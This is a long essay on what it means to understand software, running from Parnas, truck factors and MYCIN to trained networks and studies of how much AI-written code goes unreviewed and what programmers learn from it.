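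- Predicting behaviour means saying in advance what the system will do with a given input.
- Explaining an output means saying how the system arrived at a particular result, and what would have had to be different for the result to change.
- Changing the system safely means making it do something new without damaging what it should still do.
- Justifying the system means giving the reasons why it is as it is and not some other way.

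Black-box comprehension is often enough to predict what a program will do, but explaining the program usually requires white-box comprehension. Justifying it depends on knowledge that Levy and Feitelson call unboxable. Naur counts justifying and changing a program among the abilities of someone who has a theory of it, so a person who can only predict its behavior has little of that theory.

Engineers sometimes change a system safely even though they cannot explain what it did. The software engineer nelhage, who used to work on infrastructure at the payments company Stripe, spent a lot of time tracing database crashes through unfamiliar code and had to leave many unsolved. It was usually more useful to change the wider system so that it kept working when one machine failed. Engineers could then replace a crashed machine without learning why it had crashed.

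The bank's two-line rule gives a simpler example. Suppose a customer changes her phone number and the next morning tries to send 9,500 to a builder she has never paid. A clerk who has handled complaints for years but has never seen the code predicts correctly that the bank will hold the payment. The clerk cannot say whether the limit of 9,000 or the phone-number check stopped it. A programmer checks the log and finds that the limit did.

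The bank then asks the programmer to lower the limit to 5,000. She changes one number and updates the test, and the program does what the bank asked. But she doesn't know why the limit was 9,000. A retired manager does, although he can't read code and couldn't have told the clerk which check stopped the payment. At 9,000, the program held about 200 payments a day, which was as many as the staff could review. If nobody asks him, payments may pile up under the new limit and leave honest customers waiting for days.

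## Whether a group can understand what no member does

The clerk, the programmer and the retired manager each knew something about the bank's rule that the other two did not. Together they could have predicted what the rule would do, explained its decisions, changed it safely and justified its limit. Some programmers say the same of large systems: no single person understands the whole, but the team or the company does. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

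- Somebody understands each part of the system.
- The parts affect one another only through interfaces, the stated agreements about what each part offers to the others.
- The group therefore understands the whole system, even if no member does.

### Parnas and information hiding

Programmers have to work to make the claim about interfaces true. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) asked how they should divide a program into modules, the parts that different people write. The systems that people most often cited as problems were already highly modular, so dividing a program was not enough, and programmers also had to choose the right places to divide it.

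His example is a program that makes an index. It takes lines of text, produces every version of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the versions in alphabetical order. From "the old bridge" it also makes "old bridge the" and "bridge the old", so a reader can find the line under any of its words.

The usual design gave each step its own module. One module read the lines into memory, another made the shifted versions, a third sorted them, a fourth printed them, and a fifth ran the other four in order. But the modules that handled the text depended on how it was laid out in memory. If the programmers had packed four characters into each unit of memory and later switched to one character per unit, they would have had to change every module.

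In Parnas's alternative, one module stores the lines, and the others can access the text only through a few commands, such as one that returns the third character of the second word in line five. Only the storage module depends on how the text is packed, so the programmers can change the packing without changing the other modules. Parnas called this principle information hiding. Each module hides a design decision that may change, and its interface reveals as little as possible about how the module works.

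Parnas hoped that people could then study a system one module at a time. To understand the printing module in the usual design, a programmer had to know something about the reading, shifting and sorting modules too. He thought his own design avoided this, though he called that a subjective judgement. He also found a mistake in his design. The shifting module's interface promised the shifted lines in a particular order. The other modules didn't need that order, and promising it ruled out some better ways of writing the program. Parnas made this mistake in a program that a good programmer could write in a week or two, so the interfaces of a system with millions of lines of code are unlikely to be perfect.

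### How many people know each part

Programmers have a grim name for the number of people who would have to leave a project, or be hit by a truck, before it was in serious trouble. They call it the truck factor. Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, estimated it for 133 popular systems on GitHub. They could not test what thousands of developers knew, so they used the record of who had changed which file. For every developer and file, they computed a score from an existing formula:

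score = 3.293 + 1.098 × (1 if the developer created the file, otherwise 0) + 0.164 × (the developer's changes) − 0.321 × ln(1 + everyone else's changes)

Suppose Ann created a file and has changed it five times, while Ben has changed it ten times. The formula gives Ann 4.44 and Ben 4.36, although Ben has made twice as many changes. The method counts people as authors of a file if they score at least 3.293 and more than three quarters of the highest score for that file, so Ann and Ben are both authors. It then removes developers one at a time, starting with the one who is an author of the most files, until fewer than half of the files have an author left. The number of people removed is the truck factor.

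The truck factor was one for 45 of the systems and two for another 42, which together make up 65 per cent of the systems. Linux had the highest, at 57, even without the code for particular devices. The result depends heavily on which files the researchers count. Homebrew, a program that installs other software on Macs, had a truck factor of 250 with its thousands of installation recipes and 2 without them.

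Studies of larger samples had similar results. Avelino and colleagues studied 1,932 projects in 2019 and found a truck factor of one in 57 per cent and two in another 25 per cent. *A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code* (2026) applied a simpler measure to 189.9 million projects and found that in 96 per cent, a single developer had made at least half of the recorded changes. That figure provides little evidence about large systems, because most of the projects are presumably small and personal.

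Authorship is only a rough guide to understanding. Avelino and colleagues asked developers about their estimates and got usable replies from 62 systems. Developers of 49 systems agreed at least partly that the method had found the main developers, but those of only 30 agreed at least partly that losing these people would cause trouble. Developers of 27 disagreed that it would, mostly because they thought others could take over. One developer of the programming language Clojure said that even the original author has to approach old enough code "with essentially fresh eyes". Someone may also know a file well from reading it without having changed it.

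AI-written code makes the estimates even harder to interpret. Cury and Avelino (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models*, simulated what would happen if ChatGPT had written some of the code that developers added to 24 prominent projects. Most of their scenarios measurably changed the estimates of who knew what. Wheeler (2026), in *The Substrate Collapse*, argues that no adjustment can make such estimates reliable, because a person who accepts generated code may understand all of it or none. This argument is strongest where AI writes most of the code, which was not yet common when the 2016 figures were produced.

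The figures count against the claim that somebody understands each part, even if they are only roughly right. Each figure is the number of people who would have to leave before more than half of a project's files had no author, and a single file that nobody understands would make the claim false.

The Point Cloud Library, a collection of programs for processing three-dimensional scans, shows how this can happen to a large project. Its six core developers all joined in 2011. Five of them made their last changes before May 2014, and the sixth stopped in June 2015, when the project had 2,204 files. The non-profit organisation that had supported it stopped updating its website in 2014. Other people have since maintained the library and released new versions, but somebody had to find out whether anyone still knew how each of the 2,204 files worked.

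Companies lose the experts on their software too. Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, writes in *In defense of not understanding your codebase* that large technology companies commonly have code that nobody left on the staff knows. This can happen when a few people resign at the wrong moment or a program goes a year without maintenance. When Goedecke has taken over such programs, he has traced one activity through the code from beginning to end, then slowly branched out, making careful changes. His experience supports a weaker premise, that somebody could come to understand each part with enough time and a reason to.

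### When parts affect one another in unexpected ways

A company with an expert on every part of its product may still be unable to answer simple questions about it. Goedecke's *Nobody knows how large software products work* gives examples such as whether a certain type of user can use a certain feature, or how many different plans the company offers. Often only a handful of people know the answer. Sometimes nobody does, and an engineer has to investigate by reading the code, trying out the product, or changing the code to see what happens.

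Goedecke explains that the most profitable features tend to affect all the others. If a company lets large organisations set their own policies, it has to build a policy control for every new feature. If it sells the product in several languages, it has to translate every new feature. Free trials, versions that customers run on their own computers, and countries with strict laws each add similar work. Suppose a product has 200 functions and six such options that each customer either has or lacks. There are 2^6 = 64 kinds of customer and 64 × 200 = 12,800 possible questions about who can use what. One clear rule may settle thousands of them, but it is hard to know which cases are exceptions without checking.

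Information hiding helps less here, because Parnas's method puts a decision inside one module, and a rule about free trials has to take effect in many. Better design can reduce the problem, for instance by having every module check one central list of permissions. But somebody must still decide what each new function should do for each kind of customer. Goedecke writes that many behaviours result from a series of default choices, with little or no conscious intention behind them. People who document the product are then the first to discover how it works, and it may change faster than they can write.

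Unexpected interactions can also stop a system altogether. On 18 November 2025 many large websites failed for about three hours because of a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters their traffic. According to Cloudflare's report, its engineers had changed the permissions on a database so that users could see details of more of the tables they could already read, and the change worked as intended.

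Another program queried that database every five minutes to make a list of the traits Cloudflare uses to tell automated visitors from people. Its programmers had assumed the query would return entries from only one part of the database. Under the new permissions, it also returned duplicates from a second part, and the list more than doubled. The software that handled the traffic accepted at most 200 entries, to limit its memory use. When the longer list arrived, the software crashed.

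The assumption behind the query was arguably a mistake, and the software could have handled an overlong list more gracefully. But the database, the query and the limit each did what programmers had written them to do, and the failure came from their combination. The interface between the database and the query did not specify how much of the database the answer would cover.

The engineers first suspected an attack. The network kept recovering and failing again because engineers had updated only some of the database machines, and the query produced a correct list whenever it ran on one of the others. Cloudflare's public status page also failed at the same time, for an unrelated reason.

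In *Synthesis is harder than analysis*, a post on his blog Surfing Complexity, software engineer Lorin Hochstein explains why such failures are so hard to diagnose. Companies divide their systems so that each engineer needs to know only one component and the interfaces of its neighbours. When a failure crosses those boundaries, nobody knows how the whole system normally fits together, and people who each know one piece have to work it out during an emergency.

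### Knowing whom to ask

Even if each part had someone who understood it and the interfaces were sound, the group could still miss something. Suppose the bank tells all its programmers the order in which its payment checks run. One programmer understands the solicitors' exemption and another understands the phone-number check, but neither has reason to think about the other's work. A thief can still use the gap until someone puts the two facts together.

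The philosopher John Hardwig found a similar division of knowledge in science. His paper *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) discusses a particle physics experiment whose report had 99 authors. None of them could have done the experiment alone. Hardwig concluded that either a person can know such a result without having the evidence for it, or only the group knows it. He argued that a person can rationally believe a result because they have good reason to think someone else has good reasons for believing it.

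This is a good defence of programmers' trust in one another, but trusting a colleague's code is different from understanding it. A programmer who uses the command `hold_for_review` may have excellent reasons to believe that her colleague wrote it well, but those reasons won't help her explain why some held payments never reach the staff. It helps that she knows whom to ask, but she will understand the fault only when she understands the answer.

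Philosophers disagree about whether a group can understand something that its members don't. Kenneth Boyd's paper *Group Understanding* considers the view that a group understands something only if most or all of its members do. By that standard, no company understands a large product. This seems too strict, because a group can often use its scattered knowledge to do things that none of its members could do alone. It is more useful to apply the same four tests of understanding to a group as to a person.

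A telephone project from the 1970s shows a group passing some of these tests. A programmer recalls it in a comment on Hochstein's post *Nobody knows how the whole system works* (2026). In 1977 he joined a team at the research firm BNR that was building an all-digital telephone switch. The team hoped to arrange the program in neat layers, but a century of telephone engineering had left too many special cases. The company lent them a veteran engineer called George. All day, programmers went to his office, described a sequence of signals between two pieces of equipment and asked what happened next. George thought about it or looked in his binders, and the programmers put his answer into the code.

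At first the programmers merely had good reason to trust George. As his answers accumulated, they could make the switch work with equipment they had not understood before, including a switchboard from 1894. The team could do this only while its members could reach him. If George had left early, the others would have known as much as before, but the team would have lost this ability. A group's understanding therefore depends on how its members work together as well as on what each of them knows.

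The need to ask questions may help preserve the group's knowledge. The programmer Armin Ronacher, quoted in Willison (2026), writes that anyone who wanted to change a colleague's storage code used to have to read it, ask questions and perhaps consult another team. Much of this time was wasted, but some of it maintained the team's shared idea of how the system worked. Companies can also destroy such knowledge without dismissing anyone. Goedecke says they often do so when they reorganise their teams, because no team is left with experience of a particular program.

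A group may also understand a system at one time and not at another. An hour into the outage, Cloudflare employed people who knew the database, the query and the traffic software, but the company could not explain why its network was failing. By the afternoon it could explain the failure. On this view, the group sometimes understands the whole, but the two premises do not guarantee that it does. Someone also has to ask the right question and combine the answers, and nobody has done this for most of the possible interactions in a large system.

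### Hochstein, Isham and the trained network

Hochstein's own post joined a debate among programmers in early 2026 about whether it was dangerous to build software without understanding how it worked. He took his main example from *Designing Engineers* (1994), by Louis Bucciarelli, who taught engineering at MIT. Bucciarelli had heard a sociologist complain that fewer than 20 per cent of people knew how their telephone worked. He wondered whether the sociologist knew how the network chose routes for long-distance calls, suppressed echoes or used satellites, or how the telephone companies financed it all. Bucciarelli doubted that anybody knew, in this sense, how their telephone worked.

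Hochstein also points out that software companies ask job candidates what happens when someone types a web address into a browser and presses enter. A full answer would have to cover the keyboard, the operating system, the wireless signal and the transistors. He concludes that our knowledge of such systems will always be partial, and that AI will worsen a problem that already existed.

Tristan Isham replied that somebody had once known each part. The business strategist Simon Wardley made a similar point in a comment under Hochstein's post. He wrote that an executive who never looks at the code relies on managers and senior programmers who can read it, so "comprehension still remains in the chain", or at least people can recover it. He admitted that many organisations find it hard to recover.

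Hochstein and Isham can both be right, because Hochstein is talking about the whole and Isham about the parts. Isham's point matters in practice because Goedecke's experience suggests that if somebody once understood a module well enough to write it, a newcomer can often work it out again. But the point does not extend to the connections between parts. No one at the bank had ever known about the gap between the two payment checks, so there was no earlier understanding to recover.

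For a trained network, Isham's reply holds for the training program, the arithmetic and the computer chips, all of which people designed, but it fails for the weights. No one at the bank, past or present, has known what the second row of the classifier was for, so anyone who worked it out would be discovering it for the first time.

The premise about interfaces holds for the network only in a literal sense. The last row of the bank's classifier receives only two sums from the rows above it, so a change to the first row can affect the score only through the first sum. The layers of a large network also pass one another lists of numbers in a fixed format. But an interface in Parnas's sense includes an agreement about what the numbers stand for, which lets someone work on one part without studying the others. Nobody made such an agreement for the two sums. Training adjusted all three rows together,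 and if the bank retrained the network from different random numbers, the first sum might respond to something else. Researchers hope to find more meaningful parts in what they call circuits, which are sets of connected components that together carry out one identifiable computation.

Parnas observed that his two designs for the index program could produce identical machine instructions. The module boundaries were for the people who had to read and change the program, and they existed in the source code even if the running version did not keep them. A trained network exists only in the form that runs, so it has no separate source code where people could find such boundaries.

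## What the authors' intentions add to hand-written rules

Suppose the bank's programmer had typed 90000 where she meant 9000. The program would still run, like Minsky's square-root program with its mistaken last line. People would call the extra zero a bug because the bank meant to hold payments above 9,000.

A bug is a mismatch between what a program does and what somebody meant it to do. Programmers sometimes write down what they meant in a specification, which is separate from the program. More often, a reader has to infer the intention from comments, old emails and the names in the code, or ask someone.

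Intentions don't settle every case. The people who wrote the solicitors' exemption and the phone-number check never thought about a payment that involved both, so they hadn't decided what should happen to one. The bank would be right to call the gap between the two checks a bug, but it would be judging by what it wants now.

### The reason behind a rule

Even when an author made a deliberate choice, code that anyone can read may not include the reason for it. For example, only a retired manager could justify the bank's limit of 9,000. The medical program MYCIN shows what happens when authors leave out the justifications that Naur expected programmers to be able to give.

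Researchers at Stanford built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on treating infections. It applied if-then rules that the team had written with physicians. William Clancey joined the project in January 1975, and that April he wrote an essay about why he found one of its simplest rules so hard to understand. The rule was against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to young children. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he recalled that he had known what all the words meant but not why the rule was correct.

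MYCIN had a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, explains that growing bones take up the drug and that it can blacken the permanent teeth. MYCIN contained neither fact. Wallis and Shortliffe describe a similar omission in a rule that paired the antibiotic carbenicillin with a drug of another family. The rule left out the fact that the two drugs work better together against certain serious infections.

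MYCIN gave correct advice on ordinary cases without these reasons, but they matter in unusual ones. In an earlier version of his article, *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey noted that an expert can break a rule in a difficult case because he can reason about its justification. For example, a doctor might decide to accept stained teeth if a child has a deadly infection and no other drug will work. Someone who knows only the rule can't tell whether that exception is sensible or check the rule's age limit. Clancey's 1983 article gives the limit as eight years old and his 1993 recollection gives it as seven. A reader would have to know when permanent teeth form to choose between them.

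MYCIN did have a built-in explanation facility. If it asked whether a patient was a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection, the doctor could type WHY, and the program printed the rule that needed the answer. Typing WHY again brought up the rule that needed that rule's conclusion, and so on up to the question of which organism was causing the infection. Clancey discovered how little this explained when he built GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students using MYCIN's rules. The printed answers showed how each rule led to the next but gave students no reason to believe the rules.

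Adding the reasons is hard because each reason has further reasons behind it. Clancey observes that explaining the tetracycline rule fully soon involves the theory of chemical bonds. He thinks people are satisfied once an explanation reaches something familiar, such as patients not wanting black teeth. A programmer who writes a comment therefore has to guess what future readers will already know.

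Sometimes a rule's author has no good reason to record. When Clancey's team asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't, or answered slowly and tentatively. Medical students used to learn that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis because bacteria eat glucose. Biologists have since discredited this explanation, though it is still useful for remembering the rule. A rule written by a person probably has a purpose, but it may still rest on habit or a mistaken theory.

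### XCON and its 6,200 rules

Clancey also found behaviour in MYCIN that no author had a reason for. The program tried rules in numerical order, which was just the order in which people had entered them. It might ask about alcoholism before steroids, for example, only because someone had entered the alcoholism rule first.

The order of conditions within a single rule, by contrast, often mattered to its author. Some rules checked that the patient was over 17 before checking for alcoholism, on the unstated assumption that children are not alcoholics. Swapping the two conditions would not change the rule's logic, but MYCIN might then ask whether a young child was an alcoholic. Readers could not tell from the program which kinds of order they could safely change.

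This problem grows with the number of rules. Digital Equipment Corporation, an American computer manufacturer, used a program called R1, later called XCON, to check orders for its VAX-11 computers. A typical machine had about 90 components, according to John McDermott in *The Formative Years*. The program worked out which parts were missing or needed replacing and drew diagrams of how everything fitted together. Digital's factories began using it regularly in January 1980.

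*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules over seven years and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly twelve every working day. Wright (1993) cites a similar estimate from Digital, that 40 to 50 per cent of the program's product knowledge changed annually. XCON still performed satisfactorily in 1987, but it was becoming harder to change, so Digital was rewriting it in a new rule language.

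Two invented rules show how this can happen even if every rule is clear:

- If a printer cable has no printer attached, remove the cable from the order.
- If an order includes a printer cable but no printer, add a printer.

Suppose a customer orders a cable and no printer. If the program applies the first rule before the second, the customer gets neither, and in the reverse order the customer gets both. Each author could give a good reason for their rule, since Digital should not ship useless cables or leave out parts that a customer needs. But nobody decided which rule takes priority. With 6,200 rules, there are about 19 million pairs, and although the rules in most pairs will never affect each other, somebody has to find the ones that do.

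### Names that promise too much

Names are often the only trace of an author's intention that survives in the code. The bank's rule makes sense at a glance because the programmer wrote `payee_is_new` and `hold_for_review`. She could have written this instead:

```
if g1 > 9000 and g2:
    g3(g4)
```

As long as she replaced the names consistently, the computer would do exactly what it did before. The names help human readers but can also mislead them.

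In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), Drew McDermott (not the McDermott who wrote R1) attacked his fellow AI researchers for giving parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL. He argued that this was "begging the question" of whether the part understood anything, and that a researcher who did it would probably mislead himself more than anyone else. He recommended that researchers call the part G0034 and then see whether they could still convince anybody that it carried out some part of understanding. He also thought that a more honest name for the General Problem Solver, a famous early program, would have been "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher" (C2 Wiki, *General Problem Solver*). Ireson-Paine, who summarised the paper 33 years later, notes that McDermott admitted to making the mistakes he ridiculed.

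The habit continued after the programs he had in mind. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) extends his complaint to the names of tests. When models beat human scores on tests with names like "Reading Comprehension Dataset", headlines said that computers were getting better than people at reading. Mitchell objects that the tests covered only a narrow version of the skill, and that a model could often do well by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions. Phil Agre, quoted in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), went further in the 1990s. He described the practical aim of AI as building systems whose operation people can narrate in words like "planning" and "choosing", though he did not think anyone was being deliberately deceptive.

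Ordinary programs have the same problem on a smaller scale. If the bank takes over a smaller bank and fails to copy its customers' payment histories, `payee_is_new` will be true of a landlord whom a customer has paid every month for ten years. The name will then be wrong even though nobody has changed that line of code.

### Wentworth's argument about labels

John Wentworth, who works on AI safety, used the point about names to challenge the idea that hand-built models are easier to understand than neural networks. His 2022 post, *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, uses a textbook diagram in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which can wet the pavement and make it slippery. The labels make the diagram look easy to understand, but the mathematics doesn't depend on them. The same model could describe how the season affects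 bedroom temperature and exercise, how both affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. Replacing the labels with random strings leaves the model's content unchanged but makes it much harder to follow.

Wentworth takes interpretability to mean connecting the parts inside a model to things outside it. He argues that labelling a node "tree" doesn't make that connection, because people can't check that the node reliably represents trees any better than they can check a neuron in a network. He suggests it may be lucky that neural networks are winning, since their unlabelled parts at least make people's ignorance obvious.

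Several readers objected in the comments. One pointed out that the number of parts matters, since a hand-built model that solves a problem with 5 unlabelled numbers is obviously easier to understand than a network that needs 5,000. The same reader conceded that neither is easy to understand when the comparison is between a trillion numbers and a quadrillion. Whether a hand-built system could match a large network without growing to that size is a separate question.

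A researcher who works on programs that write other programs defended models whose steps people can trace. In a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, a reader can follow any result back to the answers that produced it. Another commenter doubted that this would help anyone predict what a tree as large as a language model would do in a new situation. The researcher replied that the same criticism applies to any large software system. It does, but tracing an output afterwards is still useful. The bank's programmer, for example, used the log to find which check had stopped a payment. A network's arithmetic is just as traceable, so the tree's advantage is that its steps mean something to the reader.

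Wentworth accepted the comparison with software and extended his argument to it. He wrote that variables in large programs drift away from what they supposedly represent, and that many common bugs are of this kind. He also granted that the problem is much more severe in trained systems. A commenter replied that a part mislabeled through human error seems easier to fix than one that never had a label.

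I think this answer is the strongest of the three. -

A reader who finds that `payee_is_new` is true for a customer's landlord knows that the value is wrong and should be false. An unlabelled weight of 0.52 can't be wrong in this way. Wentworth also overstates how hard it is to check a label in ordinary code. A programmer can find the lines that set `payee_is_new`, see that they search the payment history, and ask whether the history is complete.

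Another comment explains that if people chose a meaning for every neuron in advance and set the weights by hand to fit, the resulting network would be fairly easy to interpret. Much of the clarity of hand-built models comes from people assigning meanings to their parts, which training does not require.

### Whether a training objective can replace an intention

Biologists say that the human eye is for seeing and call a clouded lens a defect, even though nobody designed the eye. Perhaps the parts of a trained network can also have a purpose without a designer.

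In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, people work from the thing's physical state and the laws of nature. From the design stance, they assume that each part will do its job, as when a typist expects the bell to ring near the end of a line. From the intentional stance, they ask what it would be rational for the thing to do, given certain goals and information. Dennett thought that the best chess programs of 1971 were too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so an opponent did better to predict a program's move by working out its best one.

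The design stance needs parts with functions, but it doesn't need a designer we can consult. Dennett (1990), in *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, discusses the Antikythera mechanism, a set of bronze gears from an ancient Greek shipwreck. Nobody can ask its makers what it was for, but researchers concluded that it modelled the motions of the planets, because its gears would have done that well. Dennett treats organs the same way, saying that eyes are for seeing because natural selection favoured animals that could see.

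Training resembles selection in that a part of the bank's classifier may be as it is because it helped to match the labels on past payments. The bank could set the second sum to zero, run the old payments through again and see which frauds the classifier now missed. If most of them happened on days with many payments, the bank could reasonably conclude that the sum helps to catch frauds on those days.

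Naming the sum `busy_day` would be riskier. The number of payments that day does raise it, but a new payee lowers it by 1.15, which a reader would have no reason to expect from the name. Biologists face a similar risk. Dennett cites Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin's objection that someone can always invent a plausible story about what an organ is for. He answers that such stories lead to predictions, and that biologists learn something when a prediction fails.

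Natural selection and training differ in what counts as a mistake. Natural selection has no purpose that an eye could fail to serve, but the people who set a training objective want something from the result, and the objective may not capture it. Suppose the bank's staff never examined payments to solicitors and labelled them all honest. A classifier that learned to let every one of them through would match the labels perfectly, but it would also let through payments to the crooked solicitor, which the bank wants to stop. Mitchell describes networks that learn this sort of shortcut, giving the right answers on the training data for the wrong reasons.

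People must therefore set the standard for what counts as a bug, even in a trained network, but they need not be the people who built it. Dennett argues that an invention's users, rather than its inventor, have the final say over what it is for. If the bank uses the classifier to stop fraud, it can call a missed fraud a failure whatever the training objective was. But the bank's use gives a purpose only to the classifier as a whole, and doesn't explain why any particular part is as it is.

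Under the eleven weights, a payment to a familiar recipient can score as more suspicious than the same payment to a new one. Suppose a customer's fifth payment of the day is for £3,000. If the customer has paid the recipient before, the score is 0.12 and the bank holds the payment. If the recipient is new, the score is −0.73 and the payment goes through. A reader who found this in a hand-written rule would suspect that someone had swapped two conditions, and could look for the author or a comment to find out. The classifier may have picked up a real pattern, such as thieves making repeated payments to accounts the customer has paid before, or the result may be an accident of how the weights fitted the data. The bank can investigate by checking more payments, but no one had a reason for treating the familiar recipient as more suspicious.

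## Code written by AI that no person has read

Suppose the bank asks an AI model for a rule that holds suspicious payments to new payees, and the model writes the same two lines as the bank's programmer, including the limit of 9,000. Anyone can still read the rule in a few seconds, and it still has a purpose, because somebody at the bank wanted to stop fraud. But nobody chose the limit of 9,000, and no retired manager can explain it. If the rule is part of a 3,000-line change that passes all its tests, perhaps nobody at the bank knows it exists.

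AI-written code that no person has read is as readable as a hand-written program, and its parts have names and interfaces. But like a neural network's weights, it may contain choices that no person made. Tristan Isham's point that somebody once knew each part of a system may therefore not hold for this code.

### How much code AI writes

Anthropic and Google, which both sell AI models, have published figures on how much of their own code AI writes. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its own products by May 2026, up from the low single digits in February 2025. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75 per cent of the company's new code, up from 50 per cent the previous autumn, and that engineers approved it. EconoTimes'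 *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) also cites a survey of 1,149 technology professionals, who estimated that AI had written or significantly helped with 42 per cent of their code in 2025.

These percentages don't show how closely people directed the work, and nobody has measured the share for the whole industry. The total amount of code has also grown. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025.

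### Who reads it

Programmers usually submit a change to a shared project as a proposal, which others can discuss before someone accepts it. AI agents, which use a model to carry out long tasks with little supervision, now submit proposals too. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues examined 33,596 proposals that agents had written for popular GitHub projects in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026). They found no public record of a review for 61 per cent of the proposals. Only AI agents had reviewed another 23 per cent, and people had visibly taken part in reviewing the remaining 16 per cent. The last figure is generous because it counts comments as brief as "thanks" and commands that told an agent to fix something.

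Maintainers may have read some of the changes in the 61 per cent, because the study counts a proposal as unreviewed if a maintainer reads and accepts it without leaving a comment. The figure also doesn't separate accepted proposals from rejected ones.

In projects that also had human-written proposals in the dataset, 29 per cent of the AI-written proposals lacked a recorded review. In the other projects, the share works out at 74 per cent. In the projects with both kinds, people visibly took part in reviewing 30 per cent of the AI-written proposals and 31 per cent of the human-written ones. AI authorship therefore made almost no difference to whether a person got involved, but it did affect what people wrote. About a quarter of the human comments on AI-written proposals were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2 per cent on human-written ones.

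A company's internal records give a fuller picture because they include approvals without comment. In June 2025 the technical head of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of accepted changes per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 changes proposed by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The monthly number of changes per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90 per cent of its changes as AI-written.

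The company's number of changes grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while automated reviews rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

These percentages hide how much the unreviewed code grew. For every 100 changes that the company used to make, it now makes about 310:

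changes without human review, before = 100 × 11% = 11

changes without human review, after = 310 × 32% ≈ 99

The company's reviewers looked at more than twice as many changes as before, but they ran out of time, and the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. As on GitHub, whether AI wrote a change didn't explain the lack of review. Among changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, the AI-written ones were no less likely to get a human review.

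He and colleagues found little sign of damage. The share of changes that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is fairly good evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but weaker evidence against slower harm, because developers have to notice a fault before they can undo it, and neither measure shows whether the code is becoming harder to maintain. The company also chose its own labels for AI-written changes and may have used AI for the safer ones.

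Other firms have run into the same shortage of reviewers. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a study of 718 firms, found that after firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. At some firms, the extra code therefore seems to lead to longer waits as well as less careful reading. Anthropic says in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, its announcement of an automated reviewer, that customers report many changes are skimmed rather than read closely.

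### Experiments on what programmers learn

Programmers have to think about code to write it by hand. Lighter review matters more if the person submitting the code hasn't thought about it. Two trials in 2026 tested how much people understood after an AI had helped them.

Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin gave 52 mostly junior developers a task that required a Python library they had never used. Half of them could use an AI assistant. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored 50 per cent on average, and those who had worked by hand scored 67 per cent, with the widest gap on questions about finding errors. The assistant saved about two minutes, a difference that could have been due to chance. Participants who asked it to explain ideas did better than those who had it write everything, but participants chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations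 may already have been more eager to learn.

Sreecharan Sankaranarayanan's trial came closer to testing that explanation. He divided 78 novice programmers into three groups. One worked by hand, one used AI freely, and one had to explain each piece of generated code to a second AI model before inserting it. The two AI groups got about the same amount done, and both did more than the group working by hand. He then took the AI away and asked the participants to maintain what they had built. Of those who had used AI freely, 77 per cent failed, compared with 39 per cent of those required to explain the code.

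So people seem to be able to learn a good deal about code they didn't write, without working much more slowly, if something makes them stop and think about it. A third experiment, by Alakmeh and colleagues, is consistent with this. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in that experiment who let AI steer their work could finish their tasks but were significantly less able to explain what they had done or apply it elsewhere. All three experiments involved small tasks, and the first two involved mostly beginners. None of them shows what happens to an experienced team that works this way for years.

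### Cognitive debt and intent debt

Programmers call the extra work that messy code causes later "technical debt". Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, argues that AI may reduce this debt while increasing two other kinds. Cognitive debt is in people's heads and grows as a team loses its shared understanding of its system. Intent debt is the lack of any record of the system's goals, its constraints and the reasons behind it, so a team can reduce it by writing these down.

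The bank already had intent debt when only the retired manager knew why its limit was 9,000, but it could have asked him. If an AI model picked the number and nobody discussed it, the bank has no one to ask.

Storey, who teaches computer science at the University of Victoria in Canada, saw both debts in a student team building a product for an entrepreneurship course. By the seventh or eighth week, the team could no longer make simple changes without breaking something else. The students blamed messy code. Storey talked to them and found that none of them could explain certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together.

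Storey (2026) describes in *Cognitive Tours* how the same thing later happened to her. She had built a tool to help teams record their reasons, and in one evening of AI-assisted work on it, she made more than 20 changes without recording any of her reasoning. One change gave each student team its own site and database. The next day, the tool compared her recent changes with the project's records and put this one at the top of its list, because it contradicted an earlier design decision that the records still listed as accepted. A new colleague who trusted the records would have believed the opposite of what the code did. Some days later, Storey recorded that she had made the change as a stopgap because she could set it up quickly.

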